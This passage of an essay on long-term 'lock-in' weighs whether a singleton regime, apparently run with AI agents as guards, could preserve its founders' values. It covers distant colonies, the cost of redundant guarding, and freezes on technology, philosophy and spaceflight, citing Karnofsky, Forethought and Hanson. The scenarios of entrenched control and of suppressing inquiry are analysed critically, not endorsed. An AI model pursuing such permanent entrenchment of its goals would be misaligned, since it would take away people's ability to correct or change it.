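A regime could store copies of its goals on other planets, but those planets would be hard to govern. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so an order sent there would bring no reply for over eight years. Across the Milky Way, a reply would take up to about 200,000 years.

Forethought thinks colonies could stay loyal without orders if each expedition carried the same stable goals and an agreed procedure for settling differences when colonies met again. That would preserve the founder's values, but perhaps not the singleton, because no agency could make decisions for all the colonies.

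Having more colonies would also increase the chance that at least one went wrong. If a million colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile in a given century, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. For the whole group to be as safe as a single colony, each colony would have to be about a million times safer. If each unit of guarding halved a colony's risk, every colony would need about 20 more units. Total guarding would grow slightly faster than the number of colonies, much as the total amount of error correction grows slightly faster than the number of operations.

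In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky argues that technology could remove many of the forces that have changed societies, including death, the turnover of generations and rulers' limited ability to control events. He thinks competition between societies is the force most likely to remain. A singleton would have ended this competition on Earth, but distant colonies could bring it back.

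Karnofsky suggests that space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack, which would make each of them more stable. That would help protect a singleton's loyal colonies from a rebel colony, but it would also make the rebel colony hard to retake. To keep rebels from founding such a colony, the singleton might have to stop unauthorised departures, at least until it had occupied everything within reach.

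Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of very long-term stability "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. For technical support, he relies largely on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so Karnofsky's agreement with that essay does not independently confirm it. Nobody has yet produced a detailed engineering study of how many agents, tests and separate designs a stable regime would need.

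### Standing still

A regime that could not make its guards reliable enough could try to keep them out of situations that might confuse them. Forethought suggests that if some argument kept changing its agents' minds, simpler systems could recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. The regime could go further and stop philosophical inquiry, then technological progress, and finally all social change. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be an acceptable way to do it.

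Stagnation would remove several reasons for guarding to grow. Subjects would not invent better weapons or build machines that their watchers could not understand, and old software would keep working because nothing around it changed. The regime would still have to look for secret laboratories, but it would look for the same things every year. Caplan's stagnant world state could stay secure this way, and slow change also helped the Tokugawa shoguns.

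However, a freeze is a form of guarding, and it prevents whatever people would otherwise have achieved. Suppose the economy would have grown by 1 percent a year. After a century, a frozen economy would produce 37 percent of what it could have produced, and after a thousand years less than 0.005 percent. The security budget might stay at 1 percent of output the whole time, which would make guarding appear to have levelled off. With the lost output included, guarding would eventually take nearly everything the world could have produced.

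The loss would be smaller if the regime waited to impose a freeze. Growth has to end eventually, and a civilisation that had already invented almost everything useful would give up little by stopping. But the regime would then have to get through the whole period of rapid change without a freeze to protect it, when its guards would be least tested and its subjects most inventive.

Stopping too early could also be fatal. Forethought cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation, or causing its permanent collapse, this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation with today's technology would have a 50% chance of meeting one of these fates within about 700,000 years. An AI civilisation with nuclear power or large stores of energy could survive the darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge eruption, but it would have to build these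 before the freeze.

A ban on philosophy would reduce output much less than a ban on technology, but it might be harder to enforce because people can discuss ethics anywhere, without the equipment and supplies that laboratories need. The regime would have to monitor conversations, and it would lose the chance to find out that its founders had been wrong. Forethought raises the possibility that all institutions would behave in much the same way if they thought hard enough about philosophy. If so, only regimes that refused to think about it could preserve other values indefinitely.

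Some people want to hold the world steady to give humanity time to work out which values are best. William MacAskill, for example, has suggested a long period of reflection before anyone makes irreversible decisions. In his review, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect this period by limiting competition could freeze the values people were supposed to be examining.

A ban on leaving Earth might be the easiest to enforce, since rockets are hard to hide. It would also limit how long the regime could last. In one to two billion years, changes in the sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth, and several billion years later the sun will probably engulf the planet. A regime of machines might outlast the plants and animals, but to survive the loss of the planet it would have to send out its own ships and find a way to guard the colonies they founded.
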